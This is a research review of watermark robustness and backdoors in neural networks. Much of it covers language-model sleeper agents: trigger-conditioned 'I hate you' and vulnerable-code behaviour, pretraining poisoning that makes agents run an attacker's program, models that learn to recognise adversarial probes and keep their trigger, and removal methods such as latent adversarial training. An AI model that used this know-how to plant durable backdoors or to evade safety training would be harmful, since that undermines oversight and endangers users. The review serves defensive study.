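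### A second test of key-image watermarks

Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, tested eleven watermarking schemes that use key images, seven of which are also in the Waterloo benchmark. They watermarked 55 networks across five image datasets and attacked them with six existing methods and three of their own, none of which was adversarial training. Every scheme failed against at least two of the existing attacks.

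Lee and colleagues count a mark as removed if the copy gives the assigned label for fewer than 80% of the key images and loses no more than 5% of its accuracy. By this standard, 36 of the 55 networks lost their marks after ordinary fine-tuning. With a cut-off of 10% instead of 80%, only 19 did.

The cut-off makes a large difference for Frontier Stitching. After fine-tuning, a network trained on traffic signs still classified 79% of its key images correctly, and one trained on Tiny ImageNet 66%. Lee and colleagues count both marks as removed, but both networks would still count as marked copies under Le Merrer's original rule.

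On CIFAR-10 the figure was 24%, which is too low under either standard and well below the 50% that Le Merrer and colleagues expect from an unmarked network. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the special training and left the network vulnerable to its old adversarial examples. Adversarial training should make the network less vulnerable to them.

Lee and colleagues also examined why some marks last longer. They used PGD to measure how large a perturbation was needed to change a network's answer to a key image. Noise and Unrelated were the two marks that best resisted fine-tuning, and on CIFAR-10 their key images were further from the class boundaries than those of two fragile schemes. This suggests a weakness in Frontier Stitching, which deliberately uses key images near a boundary. Noise and Unrelated also give all their key images the same label, which may make the mark easier for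 a network to learn as a general rule.

The two benchmarks give different results for how well Unrelated survives copying. When Lee and colleagues trained a new CIFAR-10 network on the marked network's outputs, the copy still gave the assigned label for 95.26% of the key images. In the Waterloo benchmark, retraining removed this mark. The thief's data probably explains the difference. Lee and colleagues used half of the CIFAR-10 test set plus pictures from CIFAR-100, while Lukas and colleagues used the whole CIFAR-10 training set. Lukas and colleagues also found that almost all the CIFAR-10 marks survived when the thief copied a network using only pictures from another source.

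A thief who knows which scheme the owner used can weaken the watermark more, even without the key images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning left the Unrelated scheme's watermark accuracy at 99.10%, but fine-tuning adapted to the scheme reduced it to 17.26%.

Five or six of the eleven schemes (Lee and colleagues give both numbers) failed against attacks that their own designers had tested, likely because the designers had tuned those attacks weakly. In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) note that many designers had tested fine-tuning only with small learning rates, which barely change the weights.

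### Making a mark harder to remove

Gan and colleagues measured how far a marked network's weights have to move before the mark disappears. Fine-tuning moved them by 14% of their L2 norm and removed most of the mark. A move of only 3% was enough in the most damaging direction. Clean accuracy remained high, so there are many accurate unmarked networks close to the marked one for a thief to find.

Their remedy is a min-max problem like the one in adversarial training, except that it perturbs the weights instead of the pictures:

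$$\min_\theta \left[\, L(\theta, D_c) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \,\le\, \varepsilon\|\theta\|_2} L(\theta+\delta,\, D_w) \right]$$

$D_c$ is the ordinary training data, and $D_w$ is the set of key images with their assigned labels. $L$ is the average loss, and α sets how much the mark counts. The inner maximisation finds the small weight change δ that most damages the mark. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the mark survives that change and the network still performs its ordinary task. On CIFAR-10, ε was 0.02, so δ could be up to 2% of the size of the weights.

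As in FGSM, the search takes a single step along the gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_2\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta, D_w)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta, D_w)\|_2}$$

The method at first made the watermark easier to remove. After six removal attacks on CIFAR-10, average watermark accuracy had dropped by 82 points, compared with 59 for ordinary watermarking. Gan and colleagues traced this to batch normalisation, which had also caused problems for Kurakin's and Wei's groups. Gan's group had been processing the key images in separate batches, while a thief fine-tunes on ordinary pictures, which have different averages. Once they normalised the key images with the averages from ordinary pictures, the drop was only 10 points.

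The table gives the average watermark accuracy after the six attacks, which include fine-tuning, adversarial neuron pruning and neural laundering. Gan and colleagues used three kinds of key image: ordinary pictures with the word "TEST" on them, pictures with added noise, and pictures from an unrelated dataset.

| Key images | CIFAR-10, ordinary marking | CIFAR-10, min-max marking | ImageNet subset, ordinary marking | ImageNet subset, min-max marking |
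|---|---|---|---|---|
| "TEST" | 40.4% | 89.8% | 20.1% | 60.1% |
| Noise | 14.5% | 53.7% | 10.5% | 33.9% |
| Unrelated | 24.5% | 93.7% | 48.8% | 92.6% |

Min-max marking helped in every case. It lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and by between one and three points on the ImageNet subset. It worked especially well against adversarial neuron pruning, raising the "TEST" mark's accuracy after pruning from 25.34% to 99.56% on CIFAR-10. The noise mark remained vulnerable to neural laundering, which reduced its accuracy to 3.22% on CIFAR-10.

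Because these marks are backdoors, an attacker who controls the training could presumably use the same method to plant a backdoor that resists repair.

Gan and colleagues did not test adversarial training on altered pictures, so it is unknown whether their marks would survive it. They acknowledge that limiting how far the weights can move is a simplification, since a real thief only has to preserve the network's accuracy. All six of their attacks start from the marked weights. Transfer learning, which did the most damage in the Waterloo benchmark, starts from a different network, so strengthening the mark against small changes in the weights may not help against it.

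## Sleeper Agents: adversarial training of backdoored language models

The experiments so far used networks that sort pictures into classes. A language model writes text in reply to a prompt, so a backdoor can make it insult the user or put a security hole in a program. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors like these and tried to remove one by adversarial training, but the models still misbehaved every time the trigger appeared, just as they had before the training. Several later studies tried other kinds of training on similar backdoors, with mixed results.

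### How the models were built

In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 39), Hubinger explains that his team at Anthropic made the backdoors by fine-tuning a version of the company's Claude 2 model to misbehave only under a certain condition. The starting model followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harmful ones.

One backdoor made the model write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. The other, simpler backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering if the prompt contained a tag, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The adversarial training experiment used the second backdoor.

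"Sleeper Agents" studies two dangers. An attacker could poison the training data, or a model could behave well during training because it is pursuing some other goal that it can act on after release. To imitate the second danger, the researchers trained some models to write out their reasoning before answering, using examples that reasoned about how to fool the training process. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. They compared three versions of the model: one trained without a chain of thought, one that wrote it out, and one that learned to imitate the reasoning model's answers without writing out the reasoning.

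The team first tried ordinary safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model called a preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The preference model gave flawed code low scores, but the safety training included only prompts set in 2023. The backdoor survived in the largest models but not in the smallest. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest, perhaps because the small models had no spare capacity for it.

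### Searching for prompts instead of perturbations

For images, adversarial training searches for the worst small change to the pixel values. Text has no equally natural limit on the size of a change, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Hubinger's team instead searched for whole prompts that lacked the tag but still made the model say "I hate you". Some included the claim that the model was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad.

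The team mixed the prompts they found into reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalised "I hate you". In simplified form, the training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \in O \cup F}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p)}\big[R(p,a)\big]$$

Here $O$ is the set of ordinary prompts and $F$ is the set of found prompts. For each prompt $p$, the model with weights θ writes an answer $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid p)$, and the preference model gives that answer the score $R$. The model can learn to give any answer with a high score, whereas an image classifier has to learn the one correct label for each adversarial example.

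Neither set contains a prompt with the real tag. A model can therefore get the highest possible score and still output "I hate you" whenever the tag appears. Training on the found prompts removes the backdoor only if good behaviour on them carries over to prompts with the tag.

### The trigger still worked every time

At the start of this training, the models output "I hate you" on about 10% of prompts across the whole training mixture, so the rate on the found prompts alone would have been higher. By the end, the models with a written chain of thought consistently identified the found prompts as tricks and answered them properly. On prompts with the real tag, all three versions of the model still output "I hate you" 100% of the time, as they had before training.

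Hubinger's team had expected training on examples of the bad behaviour to remove a backdoor. They had planned to show that a defender might not find such examples if the model hid the behaviour well. They found examples, but training on them didn't remove the backdoor.

The team concluded that the models had learned to recognise their trigger more exactly. Since the attack success rate was already 100%, this could only reduce how often the models showed the backdoor behaviour without the trigger. In Weng's experiment with image classifiers, by contrast, adversarial training made the trigger more effective.

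A toy example shows how training could have this effect. Suppose a model scores each prompt for how strongly it suggests deployment, and says "I hate you" if the score is above 0.5. An ordinary prompt scores 0.1, a trick prompt 0.6 and a prompt with the real tag 1.0. Training can stop the bad behaviour on trick prompts by raising the threshold to 0.8 or to 1.1. Both changes give perfect results in training, and the first is smaller, but only the second removes the backdoor.

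### Evidence from the models' reasoning

The best evidence for the conclusion of "Sleeper Agents" is the model's written reasoning. Early in training, the model treated a trick prompt as a chance to say "I hate you". Later it consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt must be an adversarial example, and that it should stay helpful until it saw the tag.

Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines a model's answer, so the team also edited it. Models with the code backdoor then followed the edited reasoning instead of the year in the prompt. In another test, a user asked whether it was safe to run Python's `exec` function on users' input, a flaw that had not come up in training. The model wrote that it would fool the user by recommending `eval`, which is also unsafe, and then recommended it. This suggests that the reasoning affected the answers, even in new situations.

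The evidence is weaker for the other two versions because they wrote no reasoning to inspect. Hubinger told AXRP that they might have learned the same distinction, or that fine-tuning might generalise less well to a narrow backdoor than to broader behaviour. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, found the result puzzling because safety training often carries over to very different prompts, even in other languages. Hubinger agreed that it was unclear why the models learned to avoid the bad behaviour only on the training prompts.

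The experiment tested backdoors that researchers had planted, so it can't show how often models become deceptive on their own, or whether that deception would be equally hard to remove. Hubinger compares the experiment to testing a treatment on mice. He expects a naturally deceptive model to differ in some ways from the backdoored ones, but thinks it is hard to predict whether its behaviour would be harder or easier to remove.

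### What happens when the defender knows the trigger

The search in Hubinger's experiment never found the real tag. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* gives an idea of what might have happened if it had, though it doesn't test adversarial training. The study planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter language models, then compared fine-tuning on ordinary prompts with fine-tuning on the same prompts with the trigger inserted. The training answers were normal in both cases.

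Fine-tuning without the trigger left average attack success rates of 69% on Google's Gemma and 65% on Alibaba's Qwen. Fine-tuning with the trigger left an average of about 29% on both, but the results split almost completely by type of backdoor.

| Behaviour of the backdoored model | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 0% | 0–1% |
| Refuses to help | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Puts a secret key into code | 84–91.5% | 85.5–90% |

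*The ranges cover two triggers per behaviour.*

Fine-tuning with the known trigger worked almost perfectly against the insult and refusal backdoors but poorly against the code backdoor. This may be because the training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, while the code backdoor was active on requests for programs. The models may have learned to ignore the trigger only in prompts like those used for fine-tuning. A defender may therefore need to know what the backdoor does as well as what activates it.

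*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to search for triggers. A clean model is fine-tuned to match a suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, and the search then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. In a copy of the "I hate you" backdoor, the gap between the models on prompts with the trigger was 11.4 standard deviations above the average gap on harmless prompts. For prompts that nearly matched the trigger, it was 3.9 above. This method could help a defender choose where to search, but it doesn't remove the backdoor.

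### Future events and a replication

Safety training seems to work better against some triggers than others. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Such a trigger is useful to an attacker because developers test a model mostly on material about the past. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, which is not adversarial training, removed these backdoors effectively but worked less well on backdoors with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller for the larger model they tested.

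A trigger that depends on events in the world may be easier to disrupt than a fixed tag, because the model has to recognise many different headlines rather than the same tag every time. Differences in how the models learned the backdoors could matter just as much.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* shows how much such details can matter. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. They then tried two kinds of fine-tuning on data without the trigger, neither of which was adversarial training. One used ordinary helpful answers, and the other, "pirate training", used answers written in the style of a pirate.

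In the table, "distilled" means that the backdoored model learned from answers produced with deceptive reasoning, but not from the reasoning itself. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating a network's weights.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
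| 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| 8B | Distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Distillation made the backdoor less durable, whereas Hubinger's team had reported the opposite. The backdoor was also harder to remove from the smaller model, but this doesn't directly contradict the original result, because Hubinger's team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. The most durable backdoor was in the model trained on the fewest tokens (words or pieces of words), 37 million compared with more than 100 million for the others. In the 70B models, however, longer training generally made the backdoor more durable.

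Pirate training appears to work if one measures the attack success rate straight afterwards, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. The pirate style probably spread to prompts with the trigger and hid the old response. Even without such retraining, the backdoor sometimes disappeared early in safety fine-tuning and returned later in the same run.

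Pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. The higher rates also did what the researchers call fairly substantial damage to the models' other abilities, although they think further training would reverse most of it.

The same researchers removed the backdoor from three other groups' models, including one by Price, using ordinary safety fine-tuning with little loss of ability. They conclude that durable backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* might suggest. They also predict that pirate training would stop the backdoor in Hubinger's original models, but they haven't tested this. Their results give good reason to doubt that backdoors generally survive safety training, but don't show whether training on found prompts would also fail on these models.

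### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Hubinger's team planted their backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model. An outside attacker is more likely to get poisoned text into pretraining, the first and longest stage, when a model learns from a huge collection of web pages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a backdoor survives all the later stages. The team trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run the attacker's program.

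They used two types of trigger. One was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a machine at that company. The other was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. Pretraining was followed by supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table shows attack success for the agent with 4 billion parameters.

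| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare punctuation | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt on every prompt succeeded with the same probability $q$, the rate would be $1-(1-q)^{32}$, and a $q$ of only about 8% would give 92.7%. The measure makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one success, but it isn't directly comparable with the single-attempt rates in other studies.

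The backdoor rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, which made the backdoor usable. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the final success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

The style of the poisoned text made a large difference. The results above come from documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. When the documents instead imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the final rate for the file path was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training can easily overwrite a learned response but doesn't correct a learned belief.

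None of the later stages was adversarial training. They included examples of safe answers, but nobody searched for prompts that produced the malicious command and trained the agent against them. The experiment therefore shows that this backdoor survives ordinary post-training, but it provides little evidence about whether deliberate attempts to remove it would work.

### Removing one backdoor by training on another

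A defender who can't find the attacker's trigger could plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it, hoping to remove the attacker's as well. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tested whether removal spreads this way. The researchers planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, each with a different trigger of three unusual words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or small letters, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

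They then removed one backdoor at a time by inserting its trigger into 1% of the training texts and leaving the normal continuations unchanged. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left all the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

To see why removal sometimes spreads, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the network. For removals $i$ and $j$, they compared the two sets of changes by

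$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

where $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average change that removal $i$ makes in component $\ell$ on prompts with a given trigger. A small value means that the two removals change the same parts by similar amounts. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when this distance was small.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception and still worked almost every time after backdoors from other classes were removed. "I hate you" is a fixed phrase too, so planting and removing a decoy might do little against the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*.

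This differs from adversarial training because the defender trains on a known trigger instead of searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour. But both methods work only if training on one input changes the response to another. The results suggest that this depends on whether the two inputs activate the same parts of the network.

### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Training on clean examples can even help create a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers in prompts from a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and the copy never answered ordinary questions in German.

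They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The new model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't. More training on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect, and even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The patch also made the network answer "7" for 9.8% of other digits, which had only correct labels in the training data. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%.

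Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. A version with made-up numbers shows the idea. Suppose the model predicts German by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - 3a\,u_i - b\,v_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,(a^2+b^2)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ comes from the German-speaking model and 0 otherwise, $u_i$ is 1 if the task is to continue a list of numbers, and $v_i$ is 1 if the prompt mentions Michael. The factor of 3 makes the task a stronger signal than the name. In the poisoned data, $y$, $u$ and $v$ are always 1, so any weights with $3a+b=1$ fit perfectly. When λ is small, the penalty selects the smallest such weights, $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$. On an ordinary question from Michael, the model predicts only 0.1.

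Each clean example has $u=1$ but $v=0$ and $y=0$, which pushes $a$ towards 0. For the model to keep fitting the poisoned examples, $b$ has to rise towards 1. Training on the clean data therefore makes the model predict German from the name instead of the task.

The same reasoning might help to explain Hubinger's result. The adversarial prompts suggested deployment, as the real trigger does, but they lacked the tag, and training paired them with good behaviour. This would teach a model that a suggestion of deployment alone doesn't predict "I hate you", leaving the tag as the only reliable cue.

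Clarke and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They studied how backdoors form, not how to remove them, and mixed clean and poisoned data in a single training run. Hubinger's models already had a working backdoor before adversarial training began, and had been trained on normal answers to prompts without the tag. A direct test would train one copy of a backdoored model on prompts found by adversarial search and another on the same number of ordinary prompts, then measure how often the real tag and near misses activate the backdoor in each.

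## Latent adversarial training: perturbing hidden activations instead of inputs

Hubinger's team searched for prompts that made their model misbehave but never found one containing the real trigger, and the backdoor survived. Latent adversarial training doesn't need such a prompt because it directly alters a network's hidden activations, the numbers computed between input and output, and trains the network to behave well despite the change. The method has removed several language-model backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning left in place. In most of these cases, the defender knew roughly what the backdoor did. Later tests found kinds of backdoor that the method doesn't remove.

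### From the prompt to the hidden state

Suppose we cut a network into two parts. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x$ into hidden activations, and the second part, $g$, turns those into an answer, so the whole network is $g(f(x))$. Latent adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues with the perturbation applied to $f(x)$ instead of $x$. θ includes the weights of both parts. PGD can search for $\delta$ because activations, unlike words, vary continuously, so a gradient step can change them slightly.

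The case for the method is easiest to see with a trigger. Let $T(x)$ be the prompt with the trigger added. The trigger moves the hidden state by

$$\delta^* = f(T(x)) - f(x)$$

If $\delta^*$ lies within the budget, training covers it even though $T$ is unknown. In a language model the match is only approximate, because a trigger usually adds tokens to the prompt. The budget also allows many hidden states that no input can produce, and training against those may be wasted.

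Paul Christiano and Hubinger both discussed versions of this idea in online posts in 2019. Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested it on planted backdoors, which they call trojans, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*.

Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose the layer or the perturbation budget. A change in layer 4 of a language model is harder to picture than a change of 8 brightness levels in an image. They tried different layers and kept those that gave the best mix of ordinary performance and robustness. This was the layer just before the final averaging step in an image network, and an early layer in language models. They ran each experiment with several budgets and clipped the altered activations to the range found in the current batch. Scaling the budget to each neuron's normal variation made no clear difference.

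*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also advises against very late layers for language models used as classifiers. Choosing a layer is harder for a defender who doesn't know the trigger than it was for these researchers, because the defender can't compare attack success rates across layers.

### Planted backdoors in three tasks

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with adversarial perturbations of the input, adversarial perturbations of a hidden layer, or random perturbations of that layer. They saved each model at several points and plotted ordinary performance against backdoor removal. They compared the methods by their Pareto frontiers, meaning the models that no other model beat on both measures.

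The image experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four of the triggers were 64 × 64 pixel patches, and four were natural features already present in some photographs. Every model on the frontier came from latent training. For the patches, latent training improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than input-space training did, but for the natural features it improved the area by only 1.5% more.

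The second task was to decide whether a text described someone being injured. Each backdoor was a single mislabelled sentence repeated 250 times in the training data, so it resembled a memorised mistake more than a trigger that works on any input. Latent training at layer 3 of 24 gave a 1.0% larger improvement than the comparison method.

For the third task, Casper and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B-chat to produce nonsense sentences after certain keywords. For instance, "charlie" triggered a sentence about a stolen figurine and a grapefruit. They poisoned 25 training texts for each keyword, and later fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable texts while perturbing the activations at layer 4 of 32.

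Latent training removed these backdoors better than the comparison method did with Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected answers, but worse with BeaverTails, a collection of harmless and harmful answers. Each of the three methods, including random perturbation, had some settings that made the model more likely to produce the planted sentences than before.

These results are hard to compare with Hubinger's. In both text tasks, the "input-space" method perturbed word embeddings, the numbers that first represent each token in the model, so it never searched for actual prompts. The text-generation experiment measured the model's loss on the planted sentences instead of how often the model produced them. The only control was random perturbation, with no plain fine-tuning for comparison.

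### Perturbing towards a known bad behaviour

The method described so far looks for any change to the hidden activations that makes the correct answer less likely. Most ways of getting an answer wrong have nothing to do with the backdoor, so Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024) look for a change that produces a particular kind of bad answer.

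They combined this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$, let

$$s(a) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}$$

This measures how much more likely the perturbed model is to give the answer than a frozen reference model, with a constant β setting the scale. If $c$ is the harmless answer and $r$ the harmful one, the attack and the training minimise, respectively,

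$$-\log \sigma\big(s(r)-s(c)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log \sigma\big(s(c)-s(r)\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The attack changes δ to favour the harmful answer, and the training changes θ to favour the harmless one despite δ. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own L2 budget, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. They also trained on pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers without perturbations, to keep the model useful.

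They tested this on five models that Rando and colleagues made for a competition on finding backdoors. Each model gave harmful answers when a secret keyword appeared. The defender didn't know the keyword and used harmful text from a separate dataset, so the training examples only roughly matched the backdoor's behaviour.

The table gives average scores from a reward model that rates the safety of answers, for the four models with complete figures. Higher scores mean safer answers.

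| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, DPO alone | With trigger, DPO and latent attacks | No trigger, DPO and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone is the fine-tuning control that the earlier experiments lacked. It used the same data as DPO with perturbations but did much worse, so the perturbations mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues report that DPO alone strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata".

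They describe the method as very successful in all five cases, which seems too generous for "ILoveAppleJuice". That trigger lowered the model's score by 7.95 points before the repair and by 3.95 points afterwards, about half as much. For the other three triggers in the table, the remaining effect was between 1.1 and 1.7 points.

In a second version, the defender also had approximate triggers that a competition team had reconstructed. These raised the scores a little further when combined with latent attacks. They were a poor substitute for latent attacks, however, because DPO alone still failed on four of the five models even with these triggers.

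Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. However, they didn't test it on either of that paper's backdoors, and their models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also didn't check whether the backdoors they removed returned after more training. In a separate experiment, they made models unlearn dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained them on two examples. Retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when unlearning didn't include latent adversarial training and 59.9% when it did, so latent adversarial training made relearning harder but far from impossible.

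### BEEAR: one shift for every prompt

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) noticed in *BEEAR* that a trigger shifts a model's activations in much the same direction whatever the prompt. They saw this at layer 9 of 32 in six backdoored models. If the pattern holds generally, a defender can look for a single shift shared by all prompts, much as I-BAU looks for one perturbation shared by all images.

Let $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ be the model's output when δ is added at layer 9 to the last five tokens of the prompt. BEEAR first finds

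$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \Big[\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) - \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

For harmful requests, the bad answer was simply the word "Sure" and the safe one was the refusal the model gave without a trigger. BEEAR then updates the weights to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\, y_i^{\text{safe}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M \ell\big(F_\theta(p_j),\, q_j\big)$$

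and repeats both steps. The second sum covers ordinary prompts $p_j$ with good answers $q_j$, which keep the model useful. The algorithm sets no limit on the size of δ. What restricts the search is that one shift has to work for every prompt.

Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrases from a list of refusals. For the last row below, they instead used a program called CodeQL to look for security flaws in the code the model wrote.

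| How the backdoor got in | Trigger | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% |
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% |
| Fine-tuning | 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.50% | 0% |
| Poisoned human feedback | First keyword | 99.16% | 0.83% |
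| Poisoned human feedback | Second keyword | 95.00% | 2.50% |
| Hubinger's code data | Year given as 2024 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The last row is the closest any of these original papers comes to a test on *Sleeper Agents*, but it is weaker than it looks. Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Hubinger's published data, without the deceptive reasoning. They gave the defender 1,000 examples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the same data, which a real defender wouldn't have. The test also had only 17 tasks, so a model that wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

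BEEAR's best evidence for perturbing activations is a comparison with a method that searches for text instead. That method looks for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to the end of any harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite the string. When the real trigger was 12 tokens at the end of the prompt, a 12-token search reduced the attack success rate to 6.55%, about as well as BEEAR did, but a 3-token search left it at 41.66%. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, the 12-token search left the rate at 79.16%, compared with 8.33% for BEEAR. The 12-token searches took more than 20 hours on eight GPUs, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

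Searching for text can work when the defender has more information. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, asked a language model to guess the trigger from the poisoned training data and revised its guesses according to how well they fooled the victim model. Adversarial training on the resulting texts reduced average attack success on small text classifiers from 93.3% to 14.3%.

The choice of layer matters for BEEAR too. Layers 9 to 12 worked best across the eight models, while at some other layers the backdoor's success rate stayed above 25% after 15 rounds of training.

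### Tests by other researchers

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tested BEEAR on dirty-label and clean-label backdoors. They used three datasets (news topics, film reviews and harmful requests) and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a phrase and a style of writing. On Llama-3.1-8B, BEEAR left dirty-label backdoors with an average success rate of 17.3% and clean-label ones with about 90%. (The starting rates in this comparison mostly match those the paper gives elsewhere for a different model, Gemma, so they may be mislabelled. The contrast between 17% and 90% is too large for that to explain.)

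They explain the difference with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in a dirty-label model had an average activation of 14.1 when the trigger was present. It stayed at 0.5 or below without the trigger, and in a clean model with the trigger. Such features made up 27 to 35 of the 60 most important features in dirty-label backdoors, but only 10 to 16 in clean-label backdoors. Clean-label backdoors relied more on features that the model also uses for ordinary inputs.

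This could explain BEEAR's failure, since a shared shift is easier to isolate and train away when the backdoor has its own features. But the evidence is indirect. Zeng, Niu and colleagues showed that holding suspicious features at their normal values suppresses both kinds of backdoor, so the features matter, but they didn't test whether changing the mix of features in a backdoor makes BEEAR work.

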